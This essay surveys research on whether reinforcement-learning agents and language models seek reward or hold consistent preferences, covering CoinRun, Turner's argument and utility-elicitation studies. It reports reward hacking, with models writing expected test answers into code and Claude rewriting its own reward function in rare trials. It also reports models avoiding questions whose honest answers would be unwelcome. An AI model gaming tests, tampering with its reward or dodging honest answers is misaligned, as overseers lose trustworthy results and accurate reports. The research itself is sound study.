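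During training, going to the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it. Even without this change, the agents didn't ignore the coin entirely, since they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

The same thing happened with other kinds of cue. In one maze, agents got a reward for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was nearly always useful. When keys were plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although they needed only half. In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

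The critic provides the best evidence against the explanation that the CoinRun agents wanted reward but were wrong about where to find it. Their running to the end of the level fits that explanation, since an agent that expected reward there would do the same. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave high values to positions at the end of a level, and that the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the character continued through the wall in all 114 runs in which it got that far.

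The same rewards trained both the actor and the critic, but the actor learned to favour moving right while the critic learned to favour being next to a wall. If the actor had been seeking the reward that the critic predicted, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. This shows that the agent's only explicit estimate of reward is a poor guide to what the agent does. It doesn't quite test whether the actor has its own expectation of reward, since the actor doesn't consult the critic when it chooses a move.

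Later work focused on preventing the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could reach coins placed anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent called ACE, which kept learning on levels where the coins had been moved but received no information about reward on those levels. If that result holds up, experience without reward can also help determine which of several possible goals a reward-trained agent pursues.

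### How an agent could come to pursue its reward

An agent that predicts the reward each plan would bring and picks the plan with the highest prediction is optimising reward by construction. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximises reward and would seize control of its own reward signal, but he doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI.

A policy-gradient method can also produce an agent that follows reward. Suppose only one lever pays, the box picks which one at random every 20 pulls, and the policy's input includes the last lever pulled and what it paid. An agent that always pulls left earns 10 coins per 20 pulls on average. An agent that repeats a pull that paid and switches after one that didn't earns about 19.5, so REINFORCE will tend to produce this second policy. After training stops and the policy's numbers are fixed, the agent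 still switches to whichever lever pays. Training has made its choices depend on the payment itself, even though the training method has no model of the world and does no planning.

Training on varied tasks might lead more capable agents to seek reward. Turner acknowledges that if an agent is trained to solve mazes and write sonnets, each skill helps with only one task, while both tasks could strengthen a tendency to seek reward. But he argues that training selects just as strongly for an agent that simply does each rewarded activity. The CoinRun experiments can't settle this because they separate the coin from the end of the level but never from the reward.

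The objection is strongest for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. The robot in Turner's example has no reason to think about reward until its training is well under way. A language model's training text already covers reward and AI systems that pursue it, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about pursuing reward from the start. Turner writes in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

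"Reward hacking" is less direct evidence of reward-seeking than it sounds, because the term covers two different behaviours. One is finding an unintended solution that scores well. For example, a language model that has to write a program that passes certain tests may write the expected answers into the program. Language models do this fairly often. The other behaviour, which seems to be much rarer, is interfering with the reward itself, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. When the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude towards this behaviour in stages, the model changed its own reward function in far fewer than 1% of trials.

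A model that cheats on a test may want a high score for its own sake, or it may have learned that the task requires passing tests. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to offer the model the choice in Turner's definition, between a reward without a finished task and a finished task without a reward, in situations unlike those in training.

### What "no reward" means for a language model

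Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then train it further, often with rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks. When people use the finished model, its weights are normally fixed and it receives no reward. It therefore lacks a reward function only while in use. Its training involved rewards, and developers also choose between versions of a model by how well they score.

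PaN's connections change according to nearby activity. Training sets a language model's connections by scoring the whole network's output and calculating how each connection affected that score. A language model may have preferences that no developer intended, but they still formed under a global objective.

Stability also means something different for a language model than for a PaN network, which can lose its preference through its own activity. A language model with fixed connections starts each new conversation in the same state, so its preferences can't wear away between conversations. But changes in the wording of a question, the order of the options or the text before the question can disturb them.

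### Are a language model's preferences consistent?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, usually ten times for each prompt. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes and combined the answers.

To turn the answers into utilities, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses outcome x over outcome y is then

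P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers found the means and variances that best fitted some of the answers, then checked how well they predicted the rest.

The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce one 25% of the time. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, again more accurately for larger models.

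When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, the utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". The low rate of cycles is good evidence for a consistent ranking, but not for consistent plans. The researchers found that GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, the kind of discounting that produces the reversal in the $100 and $110 example.

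Averaging over option order is a reasonable way to remove a bias, but the resulting utilities describe an average over prompts, and the model's answer to any one prompt may differ. For example, a model that always picks the first option looks exactly like a model that is indifferent between the two options.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the rankings. They translated the questions, added typos, relabelled the options and put long software logs before the question. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, but none of these edits altered the meaning of the choice.

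Other researchers changed the framing or the situation and found less consistency. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in more specific versions. For example, in a question about two treatment programmes, it changed how the option "100 individuals are saved" was described. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) summarises that result as a substantial divergence between stated and revealed preferences. It also cites another 2025 finding that how consistent a model's values appear depends strongly on how researchers ask about them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of asking affects the gap between what models say and what they choose.

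These findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles, because a model can rank outcomes consistently under one kind of question and rank them differently, but just as consistently, under another. It would still be hard to call either ranking the model's goal.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

*Alignment Revisited* described its more specific choices as revealed preferences, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that those choices were still hypothetical. In their own experiments, 20 models had to choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose.

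In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting or converting temperatures, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. The models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

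In another, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The size of this effect implies that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model would pick the one with the less welcome answer only about 14% of the time. Nearly every model's favourite questions were ones the researchers had designed to draw out the kind of text that models write when they can write anything.

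Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, because developers reward models for tedious work and have no obvious reason to train them to avoid it. This is plausible, but the researchers had no access to models from before the reward-based stage of training, so they can't tell which stage produced a preference. The models may also favor "leisure" questions simply because they tend to choose questions that lead to text they were already likely to produce.

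More capable models again had fewer cycles, but the evidence varied between experiments. With questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67, and −0.60 after Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second position. With professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which was not statistically significant. They prefer the figures that include every model, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause. But if a model always picks the first task, its choices reflect position and show very little about which tasks it prefers. Wang and colleagues also report that a 2026 study of revealed preferences by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence.

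Economic tests give somewhat stronger support for stable preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' choices met six standard conditions for being described by a utility function, including completeness and transitivity. The results broadly supported treating the models as having stable preferences, though these differed between models from different companies. But *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences measured with one-off questions didn't carry over to strategic games. Models seemed more concerned about a partner's payoff and the environment when they answered the questions than when they played the games.

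### Will a model work for what it prefers?

If a preference is a goal, a model should be willing to act to bring about the preferred outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first measured each model's preferences over outcomes such as saving the lives of people from a particular country. Utilities fitted to some of the models' choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest, so the preferences were highly consistent.

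Next they asked each model to write essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures as competition entries. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome was near the top of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Other language models judged the two entries without knowing which outcome each would fund.

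The researchers also ran three comparisons in which something other than the model's own ranking changed. The table gives the share of decided contests that the first version won.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
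| Winning funds something harmful | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could produce better work and that the judges could recognise it, which rules out some simple explanations. A model might have ignored the promise because it didn't believe in the sponsor, but the work was poorer when the cause was harmful. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid such causes, though, so the poorer work may have been a mild form of refusal, which wouldn't require the model to weigh outcomes.

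The experiment is close to a devaluation test. It varies how much an outcome is worth to the model, by the model's own ranking, and checks whether the model works differently. A goal-directed rat presses a lever less when the pellets it earns lose their value, but these models wrote just as well for an outcome they ranked low as for one they ranked high, so their preferences didn't act as goals in this setting.

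Zhou and Ackerman's null result doesn't extend to everything a model does. They cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' persistence in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money. This is the closest of these results to goal-directed behaviour, because the models' effort changed with the outcome. It also conflicts with a general reading of the null result, although persistence over many steps and the quality of one piece of writing are different measures of effort.

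Developers can also give a model a preference on purpose. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, further training set an open model's risk tolerance to chosen levels, and the model's later choices closely matched them. Li, by contrast, could bias PaN's preferences only indirectly, for example through its wiring.
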